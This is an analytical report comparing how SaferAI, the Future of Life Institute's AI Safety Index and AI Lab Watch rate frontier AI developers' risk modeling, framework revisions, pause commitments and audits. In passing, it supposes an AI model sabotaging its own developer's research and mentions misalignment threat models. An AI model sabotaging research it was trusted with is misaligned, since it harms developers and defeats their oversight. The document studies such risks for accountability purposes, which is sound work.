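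This pattern deserves little weight, partly because it holds only if one company is left out. It also broke down once xAI published its five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon. SaferAI moved xAI up to second on risk modeling, but the Index's Risk Assessment grade depends on testing, and xAI got only a D- in Summer 2026.

### Why Google DeepMind and Meta change places

The raters in the table disagree most about Google DeepMind and Meta. AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind 16 points ahead of Meta, and the Index puts it 0.7 points ahead on a scale that ends at 4.3. SaferAI puts Meta ahead, by two points in July 2025 and by one point (21% to 20%) in the March 2026 study.

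Stelling and colleagues attributed the difference to what each rater counts. They score only the commitments in a company's framework, while the other two raters also consider model cards and published research. Meta's framework made firmer commitments on risk modeling and on monitoring models after release than Google DeepMind's, which used more phrases that left the company free to decide later.

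The category scores support this explanation. Almost half of Google DeepMind's lead over Meta on AI Lab Watch comes from risk assessment, where Stein-Perlman gave it 29% and Meta 1%. Another quarter comes from safety research. On the Summer 2025 Index, the two companies differed most in Information Sharing, where Google DeepMind got a B and Meta a D. But both got a D+ in the Safety Frameworks domain, where reviewers considered the same documents as SaferAI. The raters who looked at frameworks therefore put the two companies about level, and the large gaps came from other categories.

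Meta overtook Google DeepMind after SaferAI switched to rating only frameworks, which suggests the same thing. But Meta had no framework to score in the first edition, so the switch may not be the only reason it rose.

Meta's lead in SaferAI's study is also fragile, since scoring its published scenarios one step lower would have produced a tie. Stelling and colleagues call the different assessments complementary, which is fair as long as readers don't treat a one-point difference as a finding. On risk modeling, Meta had explained more about how its models could cause harm, while Google DeepMind had given more evidence of what its models could do, and a full risk assessment needs both.

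The other two disagreements have similar causes. Stein-Perlman ranked Google DeepMind above OpenAI mainly because of its safety research and its planning for dangerous capabilities, although he scored OpenAI slightly higher on risk assessment. The Index panel gave xAI an F for Risk Assessment and Meta a D in Summer 2025, but ranked xAI higher overall because xAI had better grades for governance and information sharing. By Summer 2026, Meta had moved ahead.

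Raters also have to decide how to score a company when it doesn't disclose information. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* describes a drawback to each option. If a rater uses a best guess, a company that is doing unusually badly gains by keeping quiet. If the rater gives a low score for silence, outsiders can't take the score at face value, and the company can tell its staff that the rater doesn't know what is going on. SaferAI and the Stanford index deliberately penalise silence, while the Index leaves the choice to its reviewers.

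### Borrowed indicators

SaferAI and the Index are not independent on safety frameworks, so their agreement there is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. For this domain, the Future of Life Institute uses the indicators that SaferAI developed and draws on evidence that SaferAI collected and provided, but the institute's reviewers decide the grades themselves.

This arrangement saves the institute's staff from repeating months of work and gives reviewers a structure that people have already tried out. But a mistake in the shared material can affect both ratings. If SaferAI's researchers missed a passage in which a company explained its risk models, the Index reviewers might never see it either. If SaferAI's account of good risk identification leaves something out, the reviewers would have to notice the gap without help from the grading sheet.

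SaferAI's judgements may also have influenced the reviewers directly. The institute published marks that are almost certainly SaferAI's from July 2025, and if the reviewers could see them while grading, their opinions would be even less independent.

Only one of the Index's six domains uses SaferAI's indicators, so the two organisations' overall rankings are more independent than their views on frameworks. But the other five domains have little to do with risk models, so any agreement that rests on them is weak evidence about developers' risk modeling.

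In Summer 2026, the reviewers praised the threat modeling of Anthropic, Meta and xAI. These were also SaferAI's top three for risk modeling in March 2026, although Anthropic and Meta had replaced their frameworks by the time the reviewers graded them. Two raters who each picked three of the five companies at random would choose the same three one time in ten. The match would be some evidence that outsiders can recognise a good risk model, but the reviewers worked from SaferAI's indicators and evidence.

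The Index similarly uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' technical safety research in its Existential Safety domain. The institute's staff added newer research and companies that Stein-Perlman had not covered. Stein-Perlman also co-wrote the 2023 scoring. Anthropic's repeated first place across scorecards therefore partly reflects the judgment of a small group of people who use each other's work.

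## How developers have responded to the ratings

Developers have said little in public about the ratings, and none has publicly credited a rating with changing anything. But most of the leading companies now answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all rewritten their frameworks since July 2025. All of the new versions except Google DeepMind's explain more about how AI could cause harm, and all four loosen the company's promises to address it.

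### What companies told reporters

Google DeepMind made the most substantial objection. SaferAI and the institute published ratings on the same day in July 2025, and SaferAI gave the company 20%, below Meta. A spokesperson told TIME that the reports left out some of Google DeepMind's safety work and some industry benchmarks, and that the company's approach went well beyond what the reports captured.

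This correctly describes SaferAI's method, since SaferAI had just stopped reading anything except frameworks. Google DeepMind's staged tests of weapons scenarios get no credit unless the framework commits to them. Any unpublished risk models behind its thresholds also get no credit, and parts of those models may be unsafe to share.

Siméon Campos of SaferAI told TIME that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies, which are what SaferAI scores. Campos also pointed out that Google had released Gemini 2.5 without sharing safety information, so for a time outsiders had no way to credit its testing. The objection therefore works well against treating the 20% as a measure of how carefully Google DeepMind assesses risk, but it is much weaker if the score measures what the public can rely on.

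This objection is also weaker against the Index, whose reviewers read research papers and test reports. The institute also let companies submit unpublished information, but its current survey has no section on risk identification, so a company that answers every question has no obvious place to describe an unpublished risk model. The institute could ask which step in an attack the company thinks most attackers fail at, and who outside the company has checked that judgement. Companies could answer both questions without revealing anything dangerous.

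The statements after the Winter 2025 Index were blander. According to The American Bazaar, Google DeepMind promised to keep innovating on safety as its models improved, and OpenAI said that it shared its frameworks and evaluations to help raise industry standards and tested its models rigorously. Neither company disputed a particular grade. xAI replied "Legacy media lies", apparently automatically. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among six companies that had not immediately responded, so OpenAI's statement probably came later or went to a different outlet. Anthropic, which has ranked first throughout, had not immediately responded to TIME in July either.

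Mistral, which finished last, objected in July 2026. It told Axios that its models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them, and customers can build the safety controls their own setting requires. The company also said that the Index's framework did not suit its approach, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story published by NDTV. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey and heard nothing.

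Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One rewards companies for preventing users from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which is very hard to do once the model is on someone else's computer. Outsiders can also study an open model more freely than a closed one. But the criminal group in the invented break-in could download the model as easily as a bank could, and it would not add any controls. Mistral could not impose rate limits or identity checks on that group after release, so it has to assess the risk beforehand. This makes a risk model more useful to Mistral than to a company that can still cut off access. Mistral also failed the Safety Frameworks domain because it has not published a framework. Meta published one in 2025 while letting people download its models.

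Axios raised the concern that the institute campaigns for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its views, which could apply to any company's grade. One of the 37 indicators rewards a company for endorsing an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, and the institute recruited signatories for that statement. Companies have reason to find this unfair, but with equal weights the indicator would count for only 1.7% of the overall grade, and it does not affect the grades for risk assessment or frameworks.

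### Who answers the survey

In the Winter 2025 edition, five of the eight companies answered the institute's survey, which Cumming presented as a first. *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) reported that they included every American company except Meta, which leaves Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The fifth was most likely Z.ai, which also answered the next survey.

In Summer 2026, Meta joined the survey and xAI dropped out. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI had not missed a survey since the first edition. The number of participants stayed at five, but the institute was now grading nine companies. Tegmark told Axios that there had been little or no interest in the survey at first and that the current participation "shows that they care". Participation has grown since the early editions, but it stopped growing after Winter 2025.

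In the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute wrote that xAI and Z.ai had shared more about how they assess risk than they had before. xAI's grade for Risk Assessment rose from an F to a D. The Index's reviewers still thought that companies neglected important categories of risk, did too little to check whether test results hold up outside the test, and relied on external reviewers who were not truly independent.

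The institute rewrote its questions on independence for the Summer 2026 survey. Its report now mentions that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay outside testers, and that other companies disclosed little about whether testers share governance ties with them or can publish freely. OpenAI's admission that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use probably came from the survey too, since one section asks about companies' internal use of models. These facts help readers judge how far to trust a test, but they don't explain why a given result would mean that a model is dangerous.

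Answering the survey also has little visible effect on a company's Risk Assessment grade. Z.ai answered in 2026 and still fell to an F, while xAI did not answer and slipped only from a D to a D-. A company that publishes its test results loses little by skipping the survey, and filling it in does little for a company with no results to publish.

### Old and new frameworks side by side

The table compares what each framework included about paths to harm before and after its latest major rewrite, and lists the promises the company loosened at the same time.

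| Developer and versions | Paths to harm, before | Paths to harm, after | Loosened in the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Almost nothing that earned marks for risk modeling | Five steps to a chemical or biological weapon | Outside tests of safeguards; immediate notice to law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | Named kinds of help, such as "dual-use scientific protocols" | Uplift in unpublished "reference scenarios" | Updates to the safety case; named oversight bodies |
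| Anthropic, May 2025 to version 3 (February 2026) | A promise to make the case that it had mapped the main threat models | Risk reports that must discuss threat models | Unilateral pause |
| Meta, February 2025 to April 2026 | A cyber scenario that ended in a compromised network | A cyber scenario that ends in casualties or financial loss, with staged tests | Pause commitment |

xAI's revision shows both tendencies most clearly. SaferAI raised its marks for risk identification and lowered them for outside verification of safeguards, outside replication of tests, auditing, escalation procedures and information sharing. In February, xAI committed to telling law enforcement "immediately" about certain threats, and in August it wrote that it "may notify" them. The two halves of the framework need each other. A list of steps toward a weapon shows where safeguards belong, and outside testers can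 show whether the safeguards at those steps hold. xAI supplied the list and withdrew its commitment to the testing.

Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 in a post titled *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Stelling and colleagues count it among the frameworks that became weaker. Version 2.0 named the sources the company would use to monitor a model after release, including misuse attempts and updated threat modeling, while version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring". An earlier threshold for AI research was a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, and the new one is a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaces three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI lowered its marks for risk tolerance, thresholds, safeguard monitoring and advisory bodies.

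Both descriptions are partly right, because the framework now covers more dangers but is less exact about each. The Summer 2026 Index lists the framework's coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal use as progress, although SaferAI had already credited version 3.0 with covering manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind has since moved to version 3.1, but its Safety Frameworks grade fell between the last two editions of the Index.

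Meta's rewrite improved its risk modeling in at least one respect. The 2025 threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, which might have excluded a model that helped with a single step. The 2026 procedure tests for help with single bottleneck steps.

One Index reviewer complained that the new framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk". Meta's change to its cyber scenario may be an example. The outcome must now involve large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, so a break-in costing one company $10 million might fall outside the framework.

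Version 3 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to write risk reports that discuss its threat models, and the Index reviewers credited it with providing for external reviews of those reports. If those reviews examine the threat models themselves, they would come much closer to what SaferAI means by outside validation than the previous policy's security audits did.

### The weakened promises to pause

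Version 3 also removed Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally. An Index reviewer described the replacement as "consideration" of a pause, depending on what competitors do. According to the institute, OpenAI now leaves room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has backtracked on its pause commitments. The reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

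A pause commitment determines what a developer does when its risk model shows more risk than it accepts. Suppose the developer in the invented example accepts an expected loss of $30 million a year. Its AI model raises attackers' success at lateral movement from 25% to 75%, and the developer's best safeguards reduce that only to 50%, which leaves an expected loss of $40 million. A developer with a firm commitment would then stop, while one with a conditional commitment would first check what its competitors are doing.

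Developers have a serious reason to check what competitors are doing before they pause. If a competitor sells an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers will use that one, and the expected loss will be $60 million whether or not the first developer pauses. The developer would only lose customers by pausing. Anthropic's May 2025 policy already contained a version of this argument, but it required the company, if it lowered its safeguards, to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

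Stelling and colleagues also report the argument that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. A company that must halt a valuable product once its risk estimate reaches a certain number has a strong motive to produce a lower one. On this view, Anthropic's risk reports should be more candid because less depends on them. That is plausible, and readers can check it over time by watching whether the reports ever reach conclusions awkward for the company.

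The argument about competitors has two weaknesses. First, it works for misuse, where an attacker can switch to another supplier, but much less well for a model that might sabotage its own developer's research. A rival's equally dangerous model does not make that sabotage less likely, so a pause would still remove part of the total risk. Second, if every developer reasons this way, none of them will pause, a point the reviewers made about all the developers that have frameworks.

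Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic publicly explained its changes at length, while xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks without providing a record of what had changed and why. Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade rose from a C+ to a B- despite the reviewers' complaint, so an executive who read only the grade would conclude that version 3 had been well received.

### Whether the ratings caused any change

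The timing of developers' revisions can't show whether the ratings prompted them. SaferAI and the institute have published ratings at intervals of seven months or less since October 2024, so any revision since then would have followed one fairly closely. Each revision also followed some other event that could have prompted it.

| Revision | Last rating before it | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| First frameworks from Meta and xAI, February 2025 | First Index, December 2024 | Deadline set by the Seoul commitments |
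| Anthropic, May 2025 | First Index, December 2024 | Release of Claude 4 days later |
| xAI, August 2025 | SaferAI and the Index, July 2025 | Need to finalise its draft; press criticism over Grok 4 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | SaferAI and the Index, July 2025 | Complaint by 60 UK lawmakers in August |
| Anthropic version 3, February 2026 | SaferAI and the Index, December 2025 | Competition; new laws in California and the EU |
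| Meta, April 2026 | SaferAI's revised study, March 2026 | Release of Muse Spark; the same laws |

TIME reported in July 2025 that xAI and Meta had improved most on SaferAI's ratings, xAI from 0% to 18% and Meta from 14% to 22%. Both had published their first frameworks after the previous edition, xAI within the six months Campos had publicly hoped for. But both companies had promised in the Seoul commitments to publish before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, and both frameworks appeared that month. That promise explains their publication better than the ratings do, though the low scores may have made it harder to ignore.

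xAI's August revision is the best candidate for a change that a rating caused. In July, SaferAI gave xAI 1% for risk modeling, using criteria that spell out what a company should publish. A month later, xAI's framework contained the five steps that SaferAI's researchers went on to praise. Two other explanations are available. The February document was a draft, so a final version was due anyway. On the same day as the July ratings, Fortune (2025) criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report and recalled the company's promises in Seoul. The press criticism would explain a new test report better than a new risk model.

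The looser wording elsewhere in xAI's revision lost it points, which suggests that the company was not trying to raise its score. Someone at xAI may have found the criteria on risk modeling useful, while other people rewrote the rest of the document without considering them. xAI has not said so, and its only known comment on a rating is the one about legacy media.

Google DeepMind's revision is evidence that the ratings had little influence. In July 2025, Campos criticised the company for making few firm commitments, but the framework it published in September had looser commitments than the previous one. Weeks before its release, 60 UK lawmakers had complained about the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Neither criticism seems to have made the text firmer. Anthropic similarly expanded its allowance for competitors'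 behaviour after SaferAI had marked the company down for the earlier version.

Commercial pressure is a more convincing explanation for the looser wording. Days before releasing Claude 4, Anthropic dropped a commitment to deal with insider threats by the time it had models that capable, a change Campos called "very bad process". Four competitors then weakened their pause commitments, at least some of them citing one another. A developer that paused could lose its position in the market, which would hurt it more than the embarrassment of a low grade.

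The new laws can explain why companies published fuller documents. The institute attributes the latest updates to approaching deadlines in the US and the EU. But the laws may also encourage vagueness. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may", the word SaferAI marks companies down for using. That incentive can't explain xAI's wording, because xAI loosened it before California passed the law.

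SaferAI expects public scoring to work through reputation. Stelling and colleagues write that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when it affects recruitment or their relations with regulators, and they cite four sources. Two are about whether a company's social record attracts employees. They suggest that a developer competing for scarce researchers has a reason to care about a bad score, but they don't show that companies change their practices after receiving one. A third is about naming and shaming corporate offenders, but a developer with no risk model has usually broken no rules. The fourth is a study of contraceptive knowledge among adolescents in Nigeria, which must be a mistake. None of the four is about AI companies, so they support a plausible mechanism and little more.

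The raters report some influence on developers. Tegmark told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he did not name a company or a decision. He may well be right, since his staff deal with the people who fill in the survey, though he also has an interest in saying so. The one specific improvement he mentioned to Kulp was Google's openness about its whistleblower policy. The survey could plausibly have prompted this, because 16 of its questions are about whistleblowing. Google DeepMind still had not published the policy by Summer 2026, so it had probably become more open mainly by describing the policy in answer to the institute's questions.

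According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after journalists reported on the policy's restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Those reports identified specific terms that employees and the public could object to, but a score for a missing or vague risk model does not.

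## What public documents can and cannot show

In twelve frameworks, SaferAI's researchers found one published risk model, xAI's five steps toward a chemical or biological weapon. The other eleven companies may have risk models that they left out of their frameworks, and at least four of them almost certainly do.

### From silence to absence

The absence of a published risk model is stronger evidence that a developer has none if developers with risk models usually publish them. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers have risk models and that one in five of those publishes them. Of the 90 developers that publish nothing, 40 have risk models, so finding nothing published should lower the estimated chance that a developer has one only from 50% to 44%. If nine in ten developers with risk models published them, only 5 of the 55 that published nothing would have one, and the chance would fall to 9%.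 These numbers are invented, but frontier developers seem much closer to the first case than the second.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all refer to risk models that they don't publish in full. The grading sheets from the Future of Life Institute show that Anthropic numbers its threat models for autonomous AI and decides which ones apply to each new model. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic decided that the first threat model, which concerns early forms of misalignment, applied and that the second, which concerns automated AI research, did not. Anthropic could hardly do this without some worked-out scenarios, but this doesn't show how good those scenarios are.

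A risk model in use normally leads to a test, a threshold or a decision about release. If a company publishes no sign of any of these, its silence about risk models is stronger evidence that it isn't using one. The institute's staff found nothing about chemical, biological or cyber testing for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Outsiders can't read the security assessments that Chinese developers submit to their regulators. But the institute's staff also report that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or sets out how to assess them, so those assessments are unlikely to contain risk models for catastrophes.

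Publication doesn't prove use either, since xAI's report on Grok 4.1 doesn't connect its tests to the five steps it had published.

### Three companies with misleading scores

A score based on public documents can be misleading. SaferAI's researchers would give low marks to a company that does careful work but publishes little of it, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such a company could score below a competitor with weaker practices and clearer documents.

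Another company may promise a lot and not follow through. xAI committed in its draft framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. It published one the next month, and it could argue that a promise in a draft wasn't yet binding. SaferAI's researchers gave xAI 75% for its commitment to disclose risk assessments publicly, one of the four highest marks on that criterion. They also report that the draft contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that the final framework in August no longer had them. Someone who read only the final framework would not know that a released model had exceeded one of the draft's thresholds.

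A third company may have a complete risk model that is wrong. Suppose the developer in the invented break-in estimated that its model raises attackers' success at lateral movement to 35%, when the true figure is 75%. It would calculate an annual loss of $28 million instead of $60 million. Since it accepts losses of up to $30 million, it would see no need for further safeguards. If the developer published all of this, it could earn very high marks while underestimating the loss by more than half. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such faults.

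The third case shows why publication is useful. SaferAI's researchers might not notice that 35% is too low, but a security expert who read the document could.

The Future of Life Institute's staff describe similar limits. Because companies control what they disclose, the staff find it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy. They also have to assume that what companies report is true because they can't verify it, which they call a significant limitation given the stakes. They chose indicators on which they could find meaningful differences between companies, and left out spending on protecting models from theft, for example, because companies rarely disclose it. Companies rarely disclose their risk models either, which may help explain why risk models count for so little in the Index.

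SaferAI answers that its criteria cover only practices that companies should document publicly. On this view, a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. As with Google DeepMind's objection, this supports the score as a rating of the document, not as a measure of how carefully a company assesses risk.

Stelling and colleagues distinguish two purposes a framework can serve. It can help a company develop its own methods, and loose wording may be reasonable while those methods are still changing. It can also let outsiders hold the company to account, which requires precise wording. They conclude that current frameworks fit the first purpose better, but they designed their scoring for the second.

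### Reasons to keep a risk model private

The best reason for secrecy is that a good risk model can help attackers. A criminal group that read the full model of the invented break-in would learn that AI helps most with lateral movement, and might learn which requests the developer's classifiers look for. A list of the steps that stop most people from making a biological weapon would be worse, because it would show a novice which skills to learn first.

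The case for withholding details that could help someone cause harm is stronger for some kinds of harm than others. The general sequence of a cyberattack is already public in catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, and Murray and colleagues published nine attack scenarios, so publishing at that level of detail seems less likely to help a competent criminal. In biology, the details that make a risk model precise are more often dangerous to publish.

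Some developers may also depend on information they are not allowed to publish, such as intelligence about real attackers or classified knowledge about weapons. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers allows for this by listing proxy evaluations for classified materials among the methods a company can use. If a developer publishes the tasks in a test, they can also end up in the training data of later models, whose scores on that test would then mean little.

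Legal exposure is a weaker reason for leaving out detail. Plaintiffs and regulators can use a company's detailed description of its risk models against it. Stelling and colleagues reply that frameworks exist to provide this kind of accountability. Many safety-critical industries face the same pressure, though lawyers may still persuade a company to write less.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential, and adds that experts would have to interpret them even if companies released them. Most readers of a published risk model could not tell whether a 50% success rate for privilege escalation was realistic.

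### What a rater could still ask for

The need to keep some details secret doesn't justify publishing nothing about a risk model. SaferAI's criteria already let companies remove dangerous information without losing marks, and a developer could describe most of a risk model without revealing much sensitive information. The table shows how this might work for the hypothetical break-in.

| Part of the risk model | What the developer could publish | What it could hold back |
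|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A mid-level criminal group breaks into a large company to extort it | The software flaws and tools it considered |
| Steps | There are five, and two of them stop most attackers | How an AI model could help with those two |
| Assumptions | 20 groups, 10 attempts each a year, $10 million lost per success | Intelligence behind the estimates |
| Tests | Separate tests cover both difficult steps, and a stated result would trigger new safeguards | The test tasks |
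| Result | Expected annual loss with and without safeguards, with a range | Known weaknesses in the safeguards |
| Outside review | Who reviewed the model, what they saw, who paid them and what they concluded | The full review, which goes to the board or a regulator |

An outsider could learn a lot from the middle column. Someone who tracks ransomware could judge whether 20 groups was too few, and a later reader could check whether the developer changed its safeguards when a model reached the stated result. A rater could also compare companies on whether their tests cover the difficult steps, without knowing what those steps are.

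A company could still invent such a summary, so the last row matters most. Brundage and colleagues recommend this arrangement for audits in general, with a summary or redacted version for the public and the full report for the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. But a reviewer's verdict is useful only if the reviewer is free to give an unfavorable one. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

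### The raters' own interests

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third in their study, but they don't explain what SaferAI contributed. G42 scored one point above the median for risk modeling, so the help doesn't seem to have produced a high score there.

G42's best marks are for governance. It got 90% for having a management committee on AI risk, while Meta came second with 25% and the other ten companies got 0%. The mark looks reasonable, since G42 names the four officers on the committee. But it also raises the peer ceiling SaferAI uses to judge everyone else, and the practice comes from a framework that SaferAI had helped to write. The ceiling for risk identification doesn't have this problem, because at least one other company matched or beat G42 on each criterion there. SaferAI could avoid this problem by having outsiders score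 G42 or by leaving G42 out of the ranking.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades, and this affects what its ratings measure. One of its indicators gives credit for endorsing the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. A company could build excellent risk models and still oppose such a ban, so this indicator measures agreement with the institute's politics more than care in assessing risk.

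The institute says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest, but reviewers can have commitments without a financial stake. David Krueger started the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Sneha Revanur leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and one indicator covers companies' positions on regulation. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgement. Reviewers who worry a lot about catastrophe would probably mark every company down, which affects the grades more than the ranking. They could also favour companies whose leaders share their worries, which would benefit Anthropic.

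Both raters also depend on judgement about individual cases. Stelling and colleagues admit that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp. But a reader who disagrees with SaferAI's published reasons can recalculate the score. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which may help its reviewers to be frank but prevents readers from checking those grades in the same way.

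### A yardstick from older industries

SaferAI's researchers call their benchmark "aspirational" and say low scores may be natural in such a young field. It is harder to judge whether aviation and nuclear power are suitable comparisons for AI at all.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives reasons to doubt that a developer can identify every important risk pathway. Existing standards for managing AI risk mostly cover systems built for a narrow purpose, and established risk management begins by defining what a product is for, who will use it and in what conditions. These are clear for an aircraft engine, but a general-purpose AI model has millions of users with different aims, so nobody can be sure that a list of scenarios is complete. SaferAI's demand that a company explain why it thinks it has mapped all the important pathways may therefore be impossible to meet honestly.

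The paper also separates problems that scientists haven't solved from problems with a settled method that companies haven't applied. A SaferAI score mixes the two. A company that doesn't have outside experts check its risk models deserves its low mark, because outside review is a familiar practice it could adopt now. But when a company gives no probability that its own AI model will sabotage its research, the low mark partly reflects the state of the science. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can set a numerical limit on catastrophic failures because engineers have decades of data on how parts fail.

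The lack of accident data is also an argument for risk modeling. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries learned their safety practices gradually from accidents, and that an AI catastrophe might be irreversible. A developer that can't learn from past disasters has more need to work out in advance how one could happen. Murray and colleagues show that this is possible for cyberattacks, even if the resulting numbers are too uncertain to base decisions on. The difference from older industries is therefore a better reason for leaving out probabilities than for not describing how a disaster could happen.

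### What companies owe regulators

New laws give regulators access to some of what the raters can't see. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Measure 2.2 of the Code requires them to develop scenarios for each systemic risk, and Measure 3.3 requires risk modeling that builds on those scenarios. Developers submit their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, but the public may get only a summary.

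A signatory could therefore have given the AI Office detailed risk models and still score close to zero with SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions, and suggest that future work could map one onto the other. But Meta, which SaferAI ranks first for risk modeling, refused to sign the Code when it came out in July 2025, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

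California's SB 53 works mainly through publication. Large developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A large developer that released a model with no such report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now break the law as well as its own promise. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

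The law requires a company to summarize the assessments it carries out under its own framework, but it does not specifically require a risk model. A company with a thin framework may therefore have to publish only a thin summary. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain much the same requirement. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

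In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the requirements of California's law. SaferAI's researchers rated the company's older scaling policy instead because they found it more comprehensive. That was a sensible way to credit Anthropic for all it had promised, but the score doesn't describe the document Anthropic wrote for the regulator.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

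Illinois will also require independent audits, starting in 2028. What these audits show about risk models will depend on what the auditors check. Anthropic's May 2025 policy committed it to an outside review about once a year, but limited the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could show whether a company had kept its promise to build risk models, but not whether the developer in the invented example was wrong to settle on 35%.

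Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would verify a company's claims and also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry, using criteria the auditors choose themselves. Auditors would see internal records and interview staff, if necessary on site and under strict confidentiality agreements. The proposal sorts audits into four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the first, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a single AI system. The second level, which Brundage and colleagues want leading developers to reach soon, involves more access to internal information and a view of the whole company. Only the fourth would rule out serious deception by the company, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

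A company can't refuse, delay or edit a rating, because the raters need only public documents. An auditor needs the company's consent unless the law requires the audit, and the company usually pays for it. Brundage and colleagues report that developers now grant access through private contracts and can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. They recommend disclosing financial ties, preventing companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and creating a body to oversee auditors. Some of them work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from a market for audits. Two SaferAI researchers and Robert Trager, who sits on the Index's panel, also co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent assessment of the ratings.

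Evaluators who work inside a developer could learn more than periodic auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access", and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could attend the threat modeling workshops that raters can't, and see whether anyone consults the results before a release. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, published in October, still treated their appointment as uncertain. If they are appointed, their value to the public will depend on whether they can publish what they find.

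Either kind of access would also allow tests of the ratings. Stelling and colleagues suggest comparing companies' commitments with their practice through model reports, case studies and interviews. Auditors could test the ratings more directly by ranking the twelve companies' internal risk models by quality and comparing that order with SaferAI's scores. With only twelve companies, the rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, would have to reach about 0.59 before chance became an unlikely explanation.
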